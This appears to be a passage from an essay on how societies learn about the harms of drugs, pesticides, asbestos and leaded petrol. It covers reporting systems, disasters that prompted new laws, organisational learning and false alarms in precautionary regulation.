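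Collecting more reports does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) found that reports rose from 4.1 per 10,000 patients with prescriptions in 2012 to 12.6 in 2020. Most of the rise came between 2017 and 2018, when companies had to start forwarding reports of non-serious reactions to the European database. Dubrall and colleagues think older estimates of under-reporting are probably out of date, but the growth in Germany was mostly in consumers' reports of milder complaints, and the rate of serious reports hardly changed.

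Reporting also depends on how much attention a drug or side effect receives. According to *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction*, professionals are more likely to report severe or unexpected reactions than familiar ones, and media coverage of the side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol, led to a surge of reports from patients. In *When Drugs Kill*, the sociologist Mathijs de Vaan (2015) found that public scrutiny of one drug increased reports about other drugs for the same condition. His preliminary results linked these increases to slower regulatory action, perhaps because they make a real signal harder to detect.

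Even a sudden rise in voluntary reports can't show how dangerous a drug is. *Spontaneous adverse drug reactions reported in a thirteen-year pharmacovigilance program* explains that nobody can calculate a rate from these reports, because they don't include how many patients took the drug or how many had the reaction. Collections of AI incident reports have the same gap. Such reports are useful for raising suspicions, which researchers then have to test in some other way.

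### Attributing harm to DDT

The insecticide DDT came into wide use in the mid-1940s. Some of its failures were obvious almost at once, such as the resistance found in Swedish houseflies by 1946, two years after DDT was introduced there. Farmers and chemical companies cared about resistance because it cost them money, and scientists began intensive research on it. Damage to wildlife attracted less attention until 1962, when the biologist Rachel Carson described hundreds of incidents of poisoned fish and other animals in *Silent Spring*. Morone and Woodhouse estimate that persuasive evidence of DDT's harmful effects took about 25 years to accumulate, and that the evidence on lead and asbestos took longer.

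Birds' eggs provided some of the clearest evidence. In *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, Ratcliffe (1967) reported broken eggs in 3 of 109 peregrine falcon nests examined in Britain between 1904 and 1950, and in 47 of 168 examined between 1951 and 1966. He also measured old shells from museums and collectors. His index of shell thickness fell from about 2 to about 1.5 after 1945, according to *DDE and birds of prey*, written by US government scientists in Patuxent Research Notes.

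The timing fitted DDT, but also anything else that had changed after the war. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found that American shells had begun to thin in 1947, in some cases by 19 per cent or more. According to the Field Museum's *Eggshells, DDT, Collections, and Study Design*, they also looked for places and species in which DDT should have had little effect. Peregrine eggs from islands off British Columbia, where scientists expected little DDT, showed no significant change. Nor did the eggs of Californian hawks, eagles and owls that ate land mammals, in which DDT accumulates less than it does in aquatic prey. A general cause, such as a change in climate, would probably have affected these eggs too.

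Biologists at the Patuxent Wildlife Research Center then fed small amounts of DDT to some ducks and kestrels but not to others, and the treated birds laid eggs with thinner shells. Finally, researchers collected eggs from wild nests. These eggs contained more DDT than had been enough to thin shells in the experiments, and those with the thinnest shells contained the most.

Biologists could have done the feeding experiments in the 1940s, without waiting through twenty years of spraying, but nobody then had a reason to measure the eggshells. They learned what to test from experience with spraying, then got much of the answer from laboratory experiments. The evidence had also been in egg collections for two decades before Ratcliffe measured it, and much of the delay occurred because nobody had checked.

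Government action overlapped with the research. The US Forest Service banned DDT spraying in strips beside water on its land in 1957, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History*. In June 1972, the EPA ordered an end to nearly all remaining domestic uses. The order took effect at the end of that year, after what the EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) calls "nearly three decades of application".

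This history gives some support to trial and error. Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that the method had failed with pesticides, but concluded that long delays had slowed the learning without preventing it. By the 1980s farmers were using chemicals that broke down much faster, and most consumers appeared to be safer than a generation earlier. But Morone and Woodhouse also thought that mistakes had so far done less damage to the natural world than anyone could reasonably have expected. They doubted that the method could work for the more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use, because watching for errors in all of them would overwhelm the people responsible.

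Possible harms to people have been much harder to attribute to DDT. *The Pine River Statement*, a review of the health evidence, reports that most case-control studies have not supported a link with breast cancer. But it also notes that most of these studies took blood long after the women's exposure, and that many of the women were too old to have been exposed to DDT in childhood or adolescence, when the breast may be most vulnerable. Cohn, Wolff and colleagues (2007), in *DDT and Breast Cancer in Young Women*, avoided the problem of late samples by using stored blood that women in Oakland, California, had given just after childbirth between 1959 and 1967, when DDT use was at its peak. Without these samples, researchers could not later have measured the women's exposure from those years. The study compared 129 women who developed breast cancer before the age of 50 with 129 who had not, with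 a median of 17 years between the blood sample and the diagnosis.

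## How disasters change laws and industries

People can take years to act on evidence against a product. American doctors kept prescribing the drug DES in pregnancy for 18 years after a trial showed that it didn't prevent miscarriage. Other harms have led to new laws within months. Most of these harms came from sudden, visible events, such as explosions or clusters of poisonings, which political scientists call focusing events.

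Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, explains why a disaster might lead to regulation when years of reports have not. Voters have little reason to study dangers that will probably never affect them, while the companies that would pay for a new rule have good reason to fight it. After a disaster, people learn about the danger from the news without much effort, and companies may accept regulation to protect their reputations. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, discuss this "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event arouses the public and the outcry pushes politicians to act. Their case study is the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

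### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and the law didn't require anyone to. Massengill made 240 gallons and began shipping it in early September as Elixir Sulfanilamide.

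On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to search for the remaining bottles, and they recovered all but about six gallons of the elixir. The missing elixir had killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013). The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Massengill would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution".

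Before these deaths, medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it. The deaths mattered because of their effect on Congress, which had been considering a new drug law for four years.

The lawyer David Cavers, who helped write the original bill, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Drafting began in March 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill that June, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings in December. Drug makers and food producers opposed large parts of the bill, and publishers feared they would lose advertising. Most newspapers ignored it. In five years the New York Times seems to have mentioned it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

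According to the FDA's own history, public outcry over the elixir propelled the bill through Congress. Cavers's account suggests a smaller effect. He thought there had rarely been reason to doubt that some law would pass, and he suspected that most of the public never noticed when one did. Opposition to the bill also continued after the deaths. In spring 1938, apple growers, who disliked federal limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit, persuaded a House committee to add a clause making it much easier for courts to block the government's regulations. The Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law than accept the clause. The House passed it anyway, and negotiators from the two chambers had to soften it.

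The deaths had a clearer effect on the law's content. In 1933 the drafters had kept to the FDA's existing role of policing products already on sale, and Cavers doubted that Congress would have accepted anything more ambitious. He also thought the elixir might well have killed people even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, although the FDA would have had a better legal basis for seizing it. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill that banned the sale of any drug not generally recognised as safe until the government had found it "not unsafe". Congress added a version of this rule to the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed in June 1938.

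The disaster helped to pass a law that was already mostly written, but the clause that would have prevented the disaster was new. Congress had replaced trial and error with a form of anticipation for new medicines.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied under the 1938 law to sell thalidomide in the United States. The sedative had become popular in West Germany, where pharmacies had sold it without a prescription since 1957 and many women took it for morning sickness (Warsh, 2018). The FDA gave the application to a new employee, the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey, because her supervisors expected it to be easy. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), it was only the second application she had reviewed, and Merrell could start selling the drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days.

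Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* lists several faults that Kelsey and her colleagues found in the application. A chemist noticed mistakes in the translation of the German documents. A pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorb thalidomide poorly, so the animal tests were a weak guide to its toxicity in people. Kelsey thought the clinical reports were incomplete and that many read like advertising testimonials. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that she restarted the 60-day clock by declaring the application incomplete. Her concerns grew in February 1961 when she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Merrell withdrew the application after doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe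 birth defects in late 1961.

More than 10,000 babies were born with deformities, mainly in Europe and Australia. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the number of American victims at 12.

Kelsey refused to approve the drug because Merrell had not shown that it was safe. While she waited for better evidence, birth defects in other countries showed that it wasn't. Defenders of trial and error can fairly point out that this knowledge came from use. But the law protected most Americans by putting the burden of proof on the seller, even though nobody at the FDA, including Kelsey, knew what the harm would be.

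The Cato article gives a less flattering explanation of the delay from a former colleague of Kelsey's, who claimed that she had lost some of Merrell's papers and kept asking for more information partly to hide the loss. This is one person's recollection, and it wouldn't explain why the chemist and the pharmacologist also found problems.

The thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass a stalled drug bill that was mainly about other issues. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry's high profits, and he wanted shorter patents, lower prices and proof that medicines worked. He made little progress until thalidomide became front-page news. Within weeks, President Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak. The Kefauver–Harris Amendments, passed in October 1962, required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

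The new law's most expensive change was the requirement to prove that drugs are effective. Thalidomide gave no particular reason for this requirement, since it was an effective sedative. The FDA also already had the power to reject unsafe drugs. For these reasons, the Cato article argues that the law had almost nothing to do with the disaster. This is slightly overstated, because the law also ended automatic approval, which had forced Kelsey to keep restarting the clock, and required companies to report side effects to the FDA.

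### Did the 1962 law cost lives?

The critics' main evidence is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, which the Cato article summarises. Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have reached the American market after 1962 if the law had not changed, and found that the actual number was 61 per cent lower. He thought the law worked like an arbitrary quota, keeping out good drugs along with bad. The Cato article concludes that many patients have died because companies never developed the medicines they needed. It adds that no study known to its authors shows that the law made drugs safer. It also quotes two drug researchers who think that even the new rules would not have stopped thalidomide, because few laboratories used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the problem and trials of normal size might have missed it.

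This applies Wildavsky's argument about the hidden harms of delay to an actual law. The paper also argues that the FDA doesn't need to certify that a drug works, because doctors and patients can find out by trying it.

DES is a good reason to doubt this last claim. Doctors couldn't tell from experience that it was useless, because most pregnancies go well without any drug. If the FDA had required a randomised trial before approving it to prevent miscarriage, far fewer women would have taken it. The Cato paper concedes that when a patient gets better, nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible.

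Requiring proof that a drug works can also make patients safer. Cavers gives the example of Banbar, a harmless plant extract that its maker sold as a treatment for diabetes. A diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die "just as surely as if the harmless weed were a deadly poison". Every drug also has side effects, which are worth accepting only if the drug does some good.

Peltzman's figure also depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the law, which is hard to know. Thalidomide had made drug companies and doctors more cautious, and some of that caution would probably have reduced the number of new drugs even if Congress had done nothing. The number of lives lost also depends on what the missing drugs would have treated and how well. Still, the law made drugs so much more expensive to develop that it very likely kept some good ones off the market. The critics are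 probably right that the law has led to some deaths, but they haven't shown that it led to more than it prevented.

### What Congress does after a disaster

The laws of 1938 and 1962 both began as bills that had stalled. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) thinks that whether a crisis leads to significant or merely cosmetic reform depends partly on whether such a bill already exists. He also lists the severity of the harm, the presence of villains and victims, how close the danger feels, and whether similar crises keep happening. Oil-spill legislation followed the same pattern. The House and Senate had been deadlocked over a liability law since 1975. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989, the House passed a bill by 375 votes to 5.

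Kahn tested whether disasters make politicians more supportive of regulation, using 380 votes on environmental issues in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. The votes were selected by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. Fifteen of them closely followed one of five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal in New York State, the accident at Three Mile Island, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl accident and the Exxon Valdez spill. Kahn compared how members voted on these 15 with how the same members voted on other environmental questions in the same year.

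On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side in votes after disasters. They were also more likely to miss those votes, perhaps because they didn't want to offend either industry or the public.

Kahn argues that support for post-disaster bills differed from support for other bills because environmentalists used the disasters to propose more ambitious laws. Members who sponsored post-disaster bills took the environmental side in about 73 per cent of their votes over the whole period, compared with 57 per cent for sponsors of other bills. When he adjusted for the sponsor's record, the difference in support almost disappeared. He had no direct measure of how strict each bill was, so his explanation is plausible but unproven. Responses to individual disasters also varied widely around the average. Members were 15 points more likely than usual to take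 the environmental side after Love Canal, and 27 points less likely after Chernobyl.

The objection about stricter bills applies less to two House votes, in 1975 and 1987, on similar proposals to make the nuclear industry liable for more of the cost of an accident. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened between the votes. Of the members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting greater liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way.

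Kahn's data make Congress look less responsive than it was, because the League usually leaves out measures on which nearly everyone agrees. After Three Mile Island, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend more on training inspectors at nuclear plants, and this vote isn't among the 380. If disasters mainly create agreement on modest reforms, the study would miss much of their effect. Its results are best read as applying to controversial proposals, which a disaster may bring to a vote without winning them a majority.

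Attention to a disaster fades quickly. In the congressional hearings Kahn counted, witnesses and members mentioned Three Mile Island 52 times in 1979–80 but only three times in 1987–88. The New York Times had mostly stopped writing about each disaster within three years. Yet Balleisen notes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because officials need time to work out what happened and what to do about it. Reformers therefore have a reason to keep a bill ready, whether or not it fits the latest disaster.

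A law prompted by a disaster can remain in force after public attention fades. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded a programme that keeps at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant. After Bhopal, Congress required factories to publish their emissions of toxic chemicals every year. After Love Canal, Congress created the Superfund programme, through which the Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion cleaning up 1,500 waste sites by 2000.

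The size of these programmes has little to do with the number of deaths. Bhopal killed more than 2,000 people, but the emissions programme that followed it cost the agency only $6.6 million in 2004. Kahn thinks Superfund grew so large because so many sites were abandoned and had no owner the government could threaten with a fine.

Relying on disasters to prompt new laws also means that some kinds of harm get more attention than others. Kahn cites the view that the public overreacts to concentrated losses and neglects dispersed ones, such as illness caused by pollution from coal-fired power stations. Three Mile Island became famous without killing anyone, whereas coal pollution killed thousands of Americans every year. Sometimes a dispersed harm becomes concentrated for a few days, as in the "killer fogs" that led to pollution controls in London, but infertility caused by DES never did. A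 society that acts only after disasters may never act on its largest harms, even when researchers have measured them.

### How long industries remember

Companies can learn from a disaster without waiting for a new law. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied whether American coal mines did so, using federal accident records from 1983 to 2006 that covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. According to a summary by Madsen's university, BYU, a fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 per cent over the next two years. The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before.

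Madsen's data couldn't show why mines improved or why the improvement faded. He suspected that a death reminds miners to follow existing safety procedures, and that this effect fades as the miners who remember the death leave. About 37 per cent of mine workers left their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only a tenth of the original workforce would remain after five years.

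The 85 per cent figure may be less precise than it sounds. Madsen says the average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. At that rate, 938 accidents would normally be followed by seven or eight more at the same mines within two years, and an 85 per cent reduction would leave about one. Large mines have more accidents than small ones, so the real numbers were probably higher, but a handful of accidents could still change the estimate a lot.

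A fatal accident also reduced the risk at other American mines, by only 2.5 to 3 per cent. This smaller effect may have saved more lives than the 85 per cent reduction at the mine where the accident happened, because it applied to many more mines. If 1,000 mines are equally dangerous, reducing the risk at all of them by 2.5 per cent prevents as many deaths as making 25 of them perfectly safe. The effect on other mines also grew stronger three or four years after an accident, which BYU's summary attributes to tighter regulation. By then, much of the reduction at the mine where the accident happened had faded.

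Organisations that launch rockets seem to remember failures for longer. Madsen and Desai, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), studied more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, and concluded that organisations learned more from failure than from success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they estimated that after a year organisations still had 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, after five years an organisation would still have more than half of the lessons of a failure and almost none of the lessons of a success.

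The statistical method behind such findings has a serious flaw, so they may not support Wildavsky's remark that there is no learning without error as strongly as they appear to.

Researchers often try to predict whether an organisation's next attempt will fail from how many times it has succeeded and failed so far. If more past failures go with a lower chance of failing next time, they conclude that the organisation has learned from its failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested this method on many simulations of 1,000 attempts, in which every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of failure, so no learning was possible. The method still regularly found strong evidence of learning from failure.

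The reason becomes clear when the record is divided into stretches that each end with a failure. Every other attempt in a stretch is a success, so the failure always comes when the number of past successes is at its highest for that stretch. Past successes therefore appear to raise the risk of failure. But the true risk never changes, so an equation fitted to the whole record has to offset this apparent increase. The only other variable in the equation is the number of past failures, which therefore appears to reduce the risk. Running totals of random events also drift in a way that makes the usual tests of statistical significance unreliable. Those tests should give a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, but with these data they did so around half the time or more.

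Bennett and Snyder then looked at nearly 112,000 liver transplants in the United States. They defined a failure as a patient's death on the day of the operation or the day after, which happened in about 1 per cent of cases. With the usual method, transplant centres seemed to learn a lot from their failures, but the apparent effect was about twice as large when the researchers assigned deaths to patients at random.

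They also checked whether a death made the next patient at the same centre more likely to survive, a simpler test that doesn't have these problems. It didn't. If anything, the next patient was about 70 per cent more likely to die, though the estimate is imprecise. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

This test is designed to detect quick learning within one centre, so it could miss lessons that take a year to put into practice or that surgeons everywhere learn from a published report. Bennett and Snyder say that organisations may still learn from failure. They list Madsen and Desai's rocket study among studies that use similar methods, but they didn't reanalyse it, and the coal study isn't on the list. For now, the claim that organisations learn more from failure than from success is plausible but poorly supported, and the 89 per cent figure deserves little weight.

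### Accidents and near misses in aviation

Madsen found that a minor accident at a coal mine reduced the risk of a fatal one by only 7 per cent, and only for a year. A minor accident on the space shuttle also had little effect. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam came off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. In January 2003 foam struck Columbia during its launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven of the crew. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned about the danger of loose foam from either flight. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports Desai's view that NASA responded so differently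 because it regarded the Atlantis mission as a success.

Aviation has gone further than most industries in trying to learn from events like the Atlantis launch. One reason is a crash near Washington, D.C., on 1 December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

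In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send it confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA runs it, so that people don't have to report their own errors to the agency that regulates them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports. Like voluntary reports of drug side effects, they can't show how often something happens, but airlines can use them to learn about each other's mistakes before anyone dies.

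Accident investigation follows a similar principle. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Balleisen suggests as a model for other fields, is a permanent body independent of the aviation regulator. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't punish anyone, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Madsen recommended the same approach for mining, where he thought investigators put too much effort into finding someone to blame.

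American airlines became very safe under this system. Between February 2009, when a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people, and January 2025, they had no crash that killed more than one person. It is hard to tell how much reporting and investigation contributed, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. Desai cites research showing that older airlines, which have more experience of failure, have fewer accidents. But Bennett and Snyder list a study of airline accidents among work whose methods may be misleading, so that evidence isn't conclusive either. Cooke (2003) theorises in *Learning from Incidents* that reporting could help because the more small incidents people report, the more causes an organisation can remove before they combine into a disaster.

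The theory depends on someone studying the reports and acting on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Safety Board then examined existing records of flights around the airport and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they had been less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had access to this information for years, but it did not permanently close the part of the helicopter route where the collision happened until March 2025.

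## Warnings that came before the damage

The European Environment Agency has published two reports with many cases in which someone correctly described a technology's harm before most of it had happened.

Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, collected 14 cases, starting with radiation injuries that doctors reported in 1896. They asked specialists in each hazard when the first credible warning came, what governments and others did about it, what the results cost, and what people could learn. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added hazards such as mercury, tobacco smoke and leaded petrol, and newer technologies whose dangers were still disputed.

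All 14 cases in the first report are regulatory false negatives, meaning real harms that governments left unregulated despite early warnings. The European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but found none of their suggestions suitable. For the second report, the editors took advice from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, who had helped to establish the dangers of asbestos. Both reports disclose that many of their authors had taken part in the disputes they described. Because the editors did not choose the cases at random, the collections can show that correct early warnings exist, but not how often early warnings are correct. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the first report, Maynard agreed that people should have paid more attention to some of the warnings, but found other cases "a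 little less clear".

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, named asbestos work as one of four dusty trades that were plainly dangerous. Doctors had already blamed the dust for lung injuries in some workers, and a medical inspector had seen under a microscope that its particles were sharp and jagged, like glass.

Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that in 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had spent ten years in the carding room of an asbestos factory. The man said that ten people were working there when he started and that he was the only survivor. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because factories took more trouble over dust. Nobody checked the story of the other deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of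 industrial disease. In the same year a French inspector reported deaths among asbestos textile workers. Gee and Greenberg put the number at about 50, but Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001) gives it as 16.

By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British government did not commission a health survey until the late 1920s. The survey covered 363 workers and found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of them, and in two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. These figures were probably too low, because the survey left out people who had become too ill to work. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, 33 years after Deane's warning.

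The historian Peter Bartrip thinks critics of this delay rely on hindsight. In *Too little too late*, he argues that before the late 1920s there were only isolated references to the danger and no compelling medical evidence. This is a good defence of Britain not banning asbestos in 1906, but a weaker defence of its failure to investigate, since an inquiry that hears about nine deaths in one room can send someone to check whether they happened. Deane had written that only reliable mortality statistics would be convincing, though she thought inspectors lacked the time to collect them.

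The 1931 asbestos rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the government brought just two prosecutions under them by 1968. Insulation workers, who often breathed more dust than factory workers, got no protection. Meanwhile, evidence of harm grew. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced all but two to asbestos. Some patients had only played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which typically appeared about 40 years later.

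Nobody had predicted that asbestos would cause mesothelioma, but if factories had strictly controlled dust to prevent asbestosis, they would also have prevented many of these cancers. Acting on a known harm can protect people from harms that nobody has discovered yet.

Asbestos also shows how experience can fail to settle whether a technology is safe. Factories gradually reduced their dust, so evidence of harm, when it appeared, always reflected the dustier conditions of decades before. Defenders of asbestos could say that the problem had been solved, as Murray did in 1906, and nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Workers made a similar mistake when Gee visited factories in the 1980s as a union adviser. They pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party and overlooked former colleagues who had died of asbestos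 diseases.

Britain banned asbestos in 1999. Forecasts at the time put future deaths from asbestos in the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 over about 35 years. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion guilders. Most experts already accepted by 1965 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, so the estimate reflects the harm from failing to act on accepted evidence. Asbestos had benefits, including protection from fire, and in 1967 the Lancet argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. That argument depended on there being no good substitute, yet many American oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s and 1950s.

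### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", or igniting their fuel too early. In 1922 another chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. He expected streets to contain too little lead to detect. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes what followed.

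In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died. At least six more died at two other sites. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, where the manufacturers blamed the deaths on careless workers and said there was no evidence of danger to the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

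Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, answered that the public had been using leaded petrol for 27 months, long enough for any poisonings to have come to light. Few people knew that the manufacturer was paying him as a consultant. His argument would have been reasonable for a poison that acts quickly, but lead builds up in the body over years.

A committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, but warned that wider use might create very different conditions and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. The committee wanted the government to keep investigating, but the Public Health Service never did. For the next 40 years, the manufacturers paid for all the research on the lead additive.

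Robert Kehoe, the leaded gasoline industry's main scientist, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be very harmful. Critics pointed out that the second group was breathing lead too, so Kehoe tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them as well. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that these levels were typical but far above natural levels. He and his colleagues used ancient remains and ice from Greenland to show that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Widespread use had made the harm harder to detect because there were hardly any unexposed people left for comparison.

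The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that General Motors planned to fit to new cars. The Environmental Protection Agency also limited lead in petrol to protect health, and its limits survived a court challenge in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. In the late 1970s, 78 per cent of young children had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level linked to lower intelligence. By the early 1990s only 4 per cent did, partly because manufacturers had also been removing lead from food cans and house paint. Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that the fall in blood lead is worth $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born in any one year.

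The country might have avoided much of this harm with technology it already had. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol, which also prevented knocking, and he praised the fuel to other engineers. Alcohol cost more than lead. By 1925 he and his employer were insisting that there was no alternative to lead. The conference ended in less than a day without a proper discussion of alternatives.

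### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes "institutional ignorance", when somebody has the relevant knowledge but the decision-makers don't, from "societal ignorance", when nobody has it. Examples of societal ignorance include mesothelioma before the 1940s and the cancers in the daughters of women who took DES.

In 1925 nobody knew how much harm small amounts of lead did to children, so this was also a case of societal ignorance. Experts had identified the question and asked for money to study it, but they stayed ignorant because the government did not pay for the research and the manufacturers had little reason to look for evidence of harm. By the mid-1960s ignorance was no longer much of an excuse for inaction on asbestos. Harremoës and colleagues thought that a lack of political will mattered even more in their cases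 than a lack of trusted information. That seems right for the later decades of the lead and asbestos histories, but less so for the early decades.

The early warnings about asbestos came from sick workers, and workers' deaths also drew attention to leaded petrol. Theory and microscopes helped, but people had already been hurt, as a defender of trial and error could fairly point out. Still, the first victims numbered in the dozens, and the hundreds of thousands or more who followed were harmed after the warnings.

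### How often do warnings turn out to be wrong?

Critics of precaution reply that there may be many false alarms for every ignored warning about a real danger. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, then checked each against scientific reviews.

A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken mandatory action against it, such as a ban or a warning label. Later evidence also had to give scientists "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk.

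| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Regulation traded one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false positives began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and several theories about flu cycles suggested that a major epidemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease that affected about one in 100,000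 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never openly discussed this. Other officials feared that distributing stored vaccine would take too long.

In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism was irrelevant to people. Regulators also held back food irradiation for years after early animal studies suggested it was harmful. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to devastate the crop again, but that didn't happen. Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable at the time. They conclude that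 false positives are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

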